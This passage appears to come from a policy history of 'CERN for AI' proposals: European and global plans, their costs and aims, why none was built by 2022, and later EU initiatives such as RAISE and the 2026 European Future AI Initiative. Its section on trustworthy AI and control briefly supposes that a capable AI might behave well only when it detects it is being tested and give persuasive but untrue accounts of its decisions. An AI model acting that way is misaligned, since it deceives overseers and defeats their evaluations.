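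Only three of the eight proposals included a cost, and all three were European plans that put competitiveness first. Their authors had particular funders in mind. The Dutch news site IO+ reported the total cost of ELLIS as €600 million at the start and €90 million a year after that. Over ten years this is €1.5 billion, which matches the letter's figures for six institutes. Marcus, Bostrom, and Fischer and Wenger wrote for the public or for governments in general, and gave no figures.

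### How well the pattern holds

Some Europeans had other priorities. Kersting hoped a CERN for AI would find the fundamental laws of intelligent behaviour, although he also wanted Europe to take the lead. The organisers of Daum's 2019 talk advertised it by asking whether Europe needed its own centre to keep up with the United States and China. Daum proposed a public institution whose AI would benefit the whole world. Both men were writing as individuals, whereas ELLIS, CLAIRE and the Humane AI consortium were seeking large amounts of public money.

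Marcus wanted public ownership, but it came second to the science. Most of his newspaper article, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, was about why AI had stalled. He then wrote that a mission to teach machines to read could change the world for the better, "the more so if it made AI a public good". He gave ownership more weight in his Geneva talk. Hill came closer to making public benefit the main point. He mentioned Stephen Hawking's fears about AI, then turned to the complaint that many current uses of AI did little for the public.

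The main aim of the Swiss plan was to reduce rivalry, closely followed by giving poorer or less advanced countries access to AI. Fischer and Wenger wanted the hub to support peaceful uses of AI, but they wrote almost nothing about war. They worried more that competition between great powers would leave other countries dependent on foreign companies and governments. They hoped the hub would show that AI "need not be a zero-sum game", in which one country can gain only what another loses.

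Others besides the risk researchers also wanted to pool resources to prevent accidents. In a shorter version of their proposal, Fischer and Wenger warned that companies faced a conflict between deploying AI quickly and making it safe, and that machine-learning systems could cause accidents their designers had not foreseen. This is close to Bostrom's argument, except for the scale of the harm. Slusallek's first argument for a shared simulator was that it could help stop driverless cars from hitting children.

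Among these proposals, only those from the risk researchers considered merging competing developers so that nobody would have to rush. The Swiss hub might have made governments less hostile to each other, but it would have been one more laboratory, and the companies and states already racing could have continued. Between 2017 and 2022, the clearest call for joint development on safety grounds was Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy's idea of a treaty on AGI. Neither that idea nor Bostrom's book produced a plan whose cost a government could have estimated.

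### Trustworthy AI and control of AI

Trustworthy AI usually means AI that is reliable, fair and explainable, and that respects privacy. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, and the system turns down too many people from one neighbourhood. The bank or a regulator can compare the decisions, find the bias and correct it. If that fails, the bank can switch the system off.

The problem of control concerns much more capable systems, which people might be unable to correct or switch off. Such a system might behave well during a test because it detected that it was being tested. Its explanations of its own decisions might be persuasive but untrue. Some research helps with both control and the bank's problem, especially research on how a model arrives at its answers. But a laboratory could solve the bank's problem completely and learn very little about control.

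Most people in the table who mentioned safety had something like the bank's problem in mind. Stix compared Marcus's idea, ELLIS and CLAIRE, and found that only CLAIRE emphasised trustworthy AI. CLAIRE's founders were also the only Europeans in the table who wanted limits on human-level AI, though their list of funding needs did not include controlling it.

Trustworthiness was partly a competitive strategy. Stix thought the EU's ambition to lead in "ethical AI" might give it "a unique competitive advantage", and CLAIRE wanted worldwide recognition for "AI made in Europe". This makes commercial sense, since a hospital, for example, may well pay more for a system that can justify a diagnosis. Customers seem less likely to pay extra for research on controlling a superintelligence, so that work depends much more on governments and charities.

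The word "aligned" causes similar confusion. When DFKI announced the Humane AI grant through the German science news service idw, it said Europe should avoid depending on AI "not well aligned with European values". The worry was that American and Chinese developers would build in the wrong values. Researchers on AI risk have the more basic worry that developers may not know how to make a very capable system pursue any chosen values. Moving development to Europe might help with DFKI's concern, but it would not help solve this technical problem.

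Zhang and colleagues were concerned with a third kind of harm, the "potentially grave risks to civil liberties and democratic values" from AI that governments use to watch and censor people. A surveillance system can do this harm while working as its owner intends, so making it more reliable would increase the harm. Preventing it depends on laws and on who has the technology, which is one reason they wanted the institute to study governance as well as build AI.

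### Later classifications

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides possible CERNs for AI by what they would produce. One kind would only provide compute for large research projects. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models safely and share the benefits widely. A "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems.

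CLAIRE's hub fits the first description best. Stanford's institute, with its plans for earthquake prediction and cheaper diagnoses, has much in common with AI for Good. Bostrom's laboratory would have built frontier AI. None of the eight proposals in the table fits the last description, because none was for a joint laboratory devoted entirely to safety research. Bostrom wanted to change the conditions under which people built the most powerful AI, and the others treated safety as one subject among many.

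This classification sorts laboratories by their work, not their motives, so it has no category for competitiveness. A European laboratory trying to overtake the United States and a worldwide one trying to end a race might train very similar models. The timing may matter too, since six of the seven works that Sastry and colleagues cite for the phrase "CERN for AI" date from 2022 or 2023, when frontier models were getting much more attention than in the years of ELLIS and CLAIRE. The label was still used loosely, as one of the seven is the Stanford paper, which had ruled out research on CERN's scale.

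The literature review *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts proposed bodies by function into seven models. One is international joint research, and another is the distribution of benefits and access. Marcus's plan would belong under both. The distinction between these models supports treating openness as a separate aim, since states can do research together and still keep the results from everyone else.

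### Where the aims conflict

Suppose a joint laboratory finds a way to train a frontier model with half the usual compute. If its purpose is competitiveness, its members will want their own companies to get the method first. If its purpose is openness, it should publish the method immediately, and rivals will benefit as much as members. A laboratory concerned with safety might neither publish the method nor share it privately with members' companies, because publication would allow more developers to build frontier models and a private release could start a race among those companies.

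ELLIS would have published its research but encouraged its scientists to start companies in partner countries, so that Europe could gain from the people it trained even though anyone could read their papers. This works when employing a paper's author is much more useful than reading the paper, so it works less well for a finished model, which a competitor can copy and run without hiring anyone.

Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to share a model without giving it away immediately. The laboratory could keep the model and let people send it requests over the internet. It could also give copies to licensed organisations in each member country, but every copy would need extremely strong protection against theft. Or it could publish the model once more capable ones had overtaken it and the risks looked low. Such a delay is a sensible compromise between openness and safety, although countries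 outside the laboratory would always be working with older technology. For its later European plan, the Centre for Future Generations proposed sharing the benefits among participating governments and businesses, which favours members over everyone else.

Membership raises the same difficulty. A laboratory meant to end a race with China may need to admit China, which a club formed to beat China has no reason to do. Sastry and colleagues describe CERN as a collaboration that included geopolitical rivals, but this is true only in a limited sense. The Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with CERN from 1967, and Russia was an observer from 1991 to 2022, but neither was a voting member. A safety laboratory would have to give rivals far more access than that while preventing their staff from leaking its most dangerous methods.

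Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival states could build trust by raising their contributions in small, matching steps. As the sums grew, any country would find it harder to hide a second project of similar size. A member with doubts about safety could withhold its next payment until the others had addressed those doubts. In a laboratory founded to catch up with the United States, the other members would be more likely to treat the missing payment as a breach and carry on without it.

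## Why no pooled laboratory was built by 2022

No government published a decision to reject a CERN for AI. The European Commission came closest, but gave only brief reasons. It cited feedback from member states and researchers when it stopped launching flagships in 2019. In 2021 it turned its lighthouse centre into a set of networks, citing the benefits of diversity. Marcus, Bostrom, and Fischer and Wenger never asked a particular government for a specific sum, so nobody had to respond to their proposals.

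Most explanations for why no laboratory was built are inferences from the complaints of people who wanted one, or from differences between AI and particle physics. An obstacle can't explain much by itself if CERN's founders also faced it and still got their laboratory. It was probably not decisive if it was still there in December 2026, when seven European states announced a joint laboratory, though this second test is weaker because much else had changed by then.

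### The missing machine

Physicists share an accelerator because no country wants to pay for one alone. When ELLIS and CLAIRE published their plans in 2018, nothing in AI cost nearly as much. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, working with the research group Epoch AI, estimated what it would have cost to rent the computers for the final training run of some well-known models:

| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated cost of final training run |
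|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | $900 |
| BERT-Large | Google | 2018 | $3,300 |
| RoBERTa Large | Facebook | 2019 | $160,000 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | $4.3 million |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | $6.4 million |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | $12.4 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Trained 2022, released 2023 | $78 million |

These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, so each project's total cost was a good deal higher. DeepMind's Go programs probably also cost much more to train than the language models of the same years. Even so, the Europeans requested far larger sums. Humane AI's €100 million a year would have covered GPT-3's final run more than twenty times, and CLAIRE's €1 billion a year more than two hundred times. A single ELLIS institute's annual budget could have paid for several such runs.

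The planners wanted most of that money for people, buildings, robots and general computing, which a large country can pay for by itself. A French or German finance minister who accepted all of CLAIRE's argument could still have asked why the money should go to a joint laboratory.

The cost of computing hardware for a leading AI model began to approach that of a particle accelerator in 2022, at the end of the period. Epoch AI estimated that the chips on which OpenAI trained GPT-4 cost around $800 million to buy. That was well below the several billion Swiss francs spent on the Large Hadron Collider, but far more than any university could afford and enough to strain most national science budgets. The trend was visible earlier. GPT-3's final training run cost about 1,300 times as much as BERT's had two years before, and Kersting pointed out in 2021 that very few groups could train such a model.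 But OpenAI trained GPT-4 in private, and governments learned what it could do only in March 2023.

So the lack of a machine is a strong explanation for 2018 but a much weaker one for 2022. There is better evidence for it than for most of the other explanations, because supporters of both kinds of plan conceded the point at the time. Marcus and Russell said in Geneva that AI needed no immense equipment, and CLAIRE's founders wrote that AI depended less than physics on a single facility.

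Even now, a computing centre is only partly like an accelerator. The Large Hadron Collider is the only place on Earth where protons collide at its energies, whereas anyone with enough money and electricity can install chips. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), the EU invited bids in July 2026 for seven very large computing centres. Seven centres are less efficient than one, but building them is still reasonable in a way that building seven copies of CERN's ring would not be, and it gives seven places a new facility.

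Dividing the money is a disadvantage at the frontier, where developers train one model on a huge number of closely connected chips. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations reported in its blueprint *Building CERN for AI* that the EU had capped its investment in the compute of each "AI factory", a smaller kind of public computing centre, at €400 million. That was enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

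### What companies paid

The ELLIS signatories were right that companies could outbid universities. The New York Times reported in 2018, citing OpenAI's tax filings, that the non-profit had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. DeepMind spent about $138 million that year on roughly 400 employees, or about $345,000 each. At that average, the €30 million annual budget of a mature ELLIS institute would have covered about a hundred people, with nothing left for other expenses.

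Salaries are a good reason to doubt that an ELLIS institute would have kept up with DeepMind, but a poor explanation for why nobody founded one. Governments set up second-rate research institutes fairly often, and none of them gave salaries as its reason for refusing this one. CLAIRE's plan also avoided most of the salary problem, because its hub would have relied on visitors with jobs elsewhere. The hub still got no further than the ELLIS institutes, which suggests that pay was not the main obstacle.

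CERN's history supports the same conclusion, since one motive for founding it was to stop scientists from leaving Europe. But the employers competing for them then were mostly American universities and government laboratories, few of which could offer young physicists company shares.

### One site, one goal

European AI researchers gave governments conflicting advice about whether to build one centre or several. This is one of the few documented explanations, because the Commission said it had used the consultation replies to plan its networks.

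The physicists who planned CERN had the same disagreement in the early 1950s. Niels Bohr and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers wanted a European laboratory to grow out of Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, while the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi and others wanted a new site with a very large accelerator. The founders more or less gave both sides what they wanted by keeping the theorists in Copenhagen for the first few years while engineers built the machines in Geneva. A compromise between ELLIS and CLAIRE would have been at least as easy, and the two groups had already endorsed each other's proposals. The disagreement between ELLIS and CLAIRE probably mattered because officials who were unsure about a central laboratory could quote distinguished scientists who opposed it.

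The lack of an agreed scientific goal was more serious. CERN's founders did not know what they would discover, but the 1953 convention committed members to building two machines of specified energy, a proton synchrotron of more than ten billion electronvolts and a smaller synchrocyclotron of about 600 million. Governments could therefore ask engineers what the machines would cost. Few AI plans contained anything so definite. Marcus's reading machine and Slusallek's traffic simulator came closest, but each man's followers or partners soon replaced his project with a much broader programme.

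By 2022 nearly everyone at the frontier of AI was pursuing the same goal of training large general models. But that goal came from companies, and a public laboratory that adopted it would have had to explain what it would do differently. That question was still open in 2024, when the Centre for Future Generations consulted officials and companies. Their first questions were what a CERN for AI should try to solve and whether it should compete directly with the American firms.

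### Nobody to write the treaty

CERN had an official sponsor almost from the start. At a UNESCO conference in Florence in 1950, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed the resolution that put a European laboratory on the organisation's agenda. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, spent much of the next few years turning it into an agreement. He had an office, a small budget and the authority to invite governments to a meeting. Two heads of government started ITER. No official with comparable authority promoted a pooled AI laboratory between 2017 and 2022. Nine governments wrote letters supporting CLAIRE, but no government or international body opened negotiations, and only they could have done so.

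European states signed CERN's convention three and a half years after de Broglie's message to Lausanne. At the end of 2021, the same length of time after CLAIRE's launch, no convention had been drafted for a pooled AI laboratory, so lack of time alone does not explain why none was built.

Germany and France came closest to building a pooled laboratory. In their coalition agreement of early 2018, Germany's governing parties promised to set up a publicly run AI centre with France. By November, the German government's AI strategy instead described a "virtual centre", a Franco-German research and innovation network. Years later, DW reported that Germany's DFKI and France's Inria were about to sign an agreement for a Franco-German AI centre with offices in both countries.

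The plans failed for lack of a sponsor, largely because politicians in 2018 could achieve most of the same goals in their own countries. Officials don't draft a treaty until someone in office wants the laboratory. The legal work was not the obstacle, since the EU could have used the same legal form as EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body.

### National strategies, fair return and rivalry

France announced €1.5 billion for AI in March 2018, and Germany promised €3 billion that November. Together that was three times the estimated ten-year cost of six ELLIS institutes. The two governments most likely to found a European laboratory therefore had the money, but spent it on their own programmes. Hoos acknowledged in 2020 that some governments feared a central hub would undercut these national strategies. That gives this explanation some direct support, although it comes from someone who lobbied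 governments rather than from a minister.

Neither France nor Germany settled on a single site for AI research even within its own borders. France chose institutes in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, and Germany expanded a group of centres in cities including Berlin and Tübingen. If the French government could not refuse Toulouse an institute, persuading Poland or Portugal to accept a single European laboratory in The Hague is unlikely to have been easier.

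The fair-return explanation, that governments withheld support because they expected too few contracts, is mostly inference, since no government said so. The supercomputer LUMI is some evidence that states would accept a shared machine in another country if they could measure their return in hours of computing time. LUMI is in the small Finnish town of Kajaani, and ten countries joined Finland's bid or paid towards the machine alongside the EU. The EU's joint undertaking owns half of the computing time. The participating countries divide the rest according to what they paid, and their scientists use it remotely.

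Countries can divide a shared computer's time into fixed shares, but a laboratory's output is much harder to divide. Belgium, for example, can't claim a fixed share of an idea that a Spanish researcher had in a Dutch building. Fair return, the principle that each country should benefit in proportion to its contribution, therefore explains why Europe pooled computers and not scientists better than it explains a general unwillingness to cooperate.

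Rivalry between the United States and China explains only some of the cases well. It made Marcus's worldwide mission and the Swiss hub very unlikely, and American limits on chip exports in October 2022 made them even less likely. But ELLIS, CLAIRE, Humane AI and the lighthouse centre needed neither power as a member. The rivalry was an argument for these projects, much as the Cold War had given Western Europe a reason to build up its own physics. By December 2026 European leaders were openly making this argument. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as saying that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year.

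### The panel that became the Global Partnership on AI

Governments that wanted to be seen cooperating on AI had cheaper options than a pooled laboratory. The most prominent began in December 2018, when Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, at a G7 conference in Montreal. Experts from governments, universities, companies and campaign groups would review what was known about the effects of AI and become a reference point for policymakers.

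The other G7 members were broadly willing, but the United States objected. American officials worried that the panel would encourage heavy regulation and repeat work under way at the OECD, which was then drafting its own AI principles. During 2019 the sponsors changed the plan to meet these objections. They renamed the panel the Global Partnership on AI, based its secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and shifted its emphasis from assessing the state of knowledge to practical projects. In May 2020 the Trump administration agreed to join and presented the partnership as a way for democracies to respond to China's use of AI for surveillance.

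Fourteen countries and the EU launched the partnership on 15 June 2020. The founders included all of the G7, India, Mexico and Singapore, but not China. Its experts formed working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. Two centres of expertise supported them, one in Montreal and one at Inria in Paris. The Canadian and Quebec governments gave the Montreal centre about C$15 million over five years. By late 2022 the partnership had 29 members, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

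None of this amounted to a laboratory. The experts kept their jobs elsewhere and mostly wrote reports or ran small pilot projects, for example on data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it describes. The partnership had no research computers to share and no sizeable scientific staff, so it couldn't carry out the research it could recommend to governments for funding.

There is little evidence that the partnership took the place of a laboratory. None of its founders had been planning one, and Zhang and colleagues treated the two as complementary in 2022. At most, the partnership took up some of the diplomatic attention available for AI. Agreeing on it took eighteen months even though it had almost no money, which suggests that a laboratory might have taken longer.

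The substitution is clearer with the lighthouse centre, whose name the Commission gave to its networks. The €50 million for the first four networks and their coordinator would have funded CLAIRE's hub and programmes for less than three weeks.

### The Commission adopts the name

People still used the phrase "CERN for AI" after the plans for one had lapsed. In June 2023 a letter in the Financial Times dismissed such talk as rhetoric. That was a little unfair to CLAIRE, which had estimated the cost of its proposed hub, but it was a fairly accurate description of how most politicians used the phrase.

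Von der Leyen became the idea's first powerful sponsor in July 2024, after researchers had gone six years without one. In her programme for a second term as Commission president, she promised a European AI research council in which Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". What happened next therefore helps show how much the lack of a sponsor had mattered.

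The Centre for Future Generations tried to supply the design. Its blueprint borrows more from DARPA, the American defence research agency, than from CERN. DARPA gives individual programme directors money and broad freedom to fund outside teams. In the European version, programme directors would pay universities and companies for some of the research, while permanent in-house teams would do anything that needed close collaboration or tight security. The research would cover understanding how models work, making them reliable, building large systems, applying them to social problems and designing better hardware.

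Member countries would keep control through a board of their representatives. One expert panel would check whether the work still served the institution's mission, and another would advise on scaling up and releasing models. The first members would be EU states and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Others would be offered lower tiers of membership later. The centre recommended a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC, as the legal form.

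CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. That is more than €10 billion a year, over ten times what CLAIRE had asked for in 2018. Some of the difference reflects greater ambition, but most is probably due to the price of compute. The need for such expensive equipment made the comparison with CERN much more apt in this respect, but it also made a shared laboratory much harder to afford.

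The Commission's own efforts were more modest and more scattered. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen presented the gigafactories as Europe's version of CERN. MediaPost's *EU Commission Launches InvestAI Initiative, Urges Open-Source Approach* quotes her as conceding that AI differed in needing more capital and "the private sector to be fully involved". In November 2025 the Commission launched a €107 million pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is a distributed institute, or in the terms of 2018 a network of excellence, that helps scientists in existing laboratories use AI and gives them access to compute and data.

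In an article for the news service Science Business, Hoos and Irgens, two of CLAIRE's founders, wrote that the Commission was playing with words. They said the gigafactories were a series of supercomputers and the Commission's programme for AI in science was largely a bundle of ordinary research calls. They listed six features behind CERN's success: states created it by treaty; it takes only public money, which keeps companies, single governments and bodies such as the Commission from controlling it; each member appoints a scientific and a political delegate; the funding is large and lasts for decades; people and equipment are in one place; and scientists from every member state come for a while, then take home what they have learned.

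RAISE has a little of the last feature on Hoos and Irgens's list and almost none of the others. Hoos and Irgens have a stake in the definition because they help run CLAIRE's successor, which has wanted a real CERN for AI for years, but their list describes CERN fairly. Having a sponsor was evidently not enough to get a central laboratory built. The Commission could fund networks with its own money without anyone's permission, but a central laboratory needed particular governments to commit.

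### The European Future AI Initiative

At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany announced plans for frontier AI and other technologies, along with €12 billion in promised private investment, according to the Jacques Delors Centre. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes the AI part as a non-profit that France, Germany and the Commission would launch in the first quarter of 2026, open to other countries, investors and charities. Its sponsors wanted it to become the best-funded non-profit of its kind worldwide. By January 2026, thirty leading scientists supported the plan and the launch was set for late March, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*.

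The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which appears to be the same project under a new name, came on 2 December 2026 with the backing of five more governments. The Élysée confirms that it combines public computing capacity with private money. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. The total is more than €1 billion, so public computing time presumably accounts for most of the remaining €200 million or so.

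EFAI's founders solved the sponsorship problem by keeping the group small, so that seven governments could proceed without waiting for twenty-seven, and by using a non-profit, which did not need a treaty. They also made it easy for states to contribute, because a country that already owns part of a supercomputer can offer time on it without sending cash abroad. This is close to the arrangement that had worked for LUMI. The founders also no longer had to argue about whether AI research needs expensive equipment.

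Fear of dependence on foreign suppliers very probably also led the seven governments to launch EFAI. Von der Leyen made her remark about restricted technology at the Paris summit where they launched it, and Telecompaper reports that the laboratory is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. European researchers had warned of such dependence in 2018, but a minister could then still buy nearly anything from an American company and expect to go on doing so.

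National strategies and cheaper substitutes were as common in 2026 as in 2018, which suggests that neither can block a laboratory when governments want one badly enough. Scientists have not settled on a narrow goal either. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early priorities as reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), systems that carry out tasks by themselves, AI for robots and other physical machines, and models of how the world works. Seven governments can each find something they like in this list, but it probably covers more than the budget can fund.

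EFAI does better than RAISE on Hoos and Irgens's six features but falls well short of CERN. It is meant to be an actual laboratory, so it may bring people together in a way that a network cannot. But no treaty binds the seven states to keep paying, five years is a short commitment, and companies supply four-fifths of the budget. Those companies will expect some influence over the research, a possibility that CERN's founders excluded.

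EFAI's budget is also small compared with the spending of the companies it hopes to rival. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*, reports that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, while Alphabet planned up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. EFAI's entire budget equals about two days of Amazon's planned capital spending. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and most of what these companies build serves customers instead of research. Mistral, the leading European developer of language models, is a fairer comparison. DW reports that it raised around €1.7 billion in September 2025, well above EFAI's reported starting budget.

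CFG cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, the year EFAI should open. EFAI has about that much to cover five years of salaries and experiments, so it can hardly train one frontier model after another. It could still do valuable work on methods that need less compute, or make models more reliable in ways that a company under pressure to release its next product would neglect.

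Speed matters because, according to CFG, the cost of developing a frontier model multiplies by 3.5 every year. If that continued for the five years that CERN took to go from idea to treaty, a model costing $10 million at the start of the talks would have a successor costing about $5 billion by the time the treaty took effect. A body that governments can open about eighteen months after first announcing it avoids some of this increase, but gives up the permanence that a treaty provides.

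Other publicly funded research efforts will operate alongside EFAI. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition that will pay one team to train a large European model. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running another. According to the OECD policy database's *SPRIND Next Frontier AI* (2026), it will divide €125 million among up to ten teams over two years and prepare up to three of them to raise €1 billion rounds from investors. If all three succeed, Europe will have three private laboratories, each with about as much money as EFAI, which European governments founded together.
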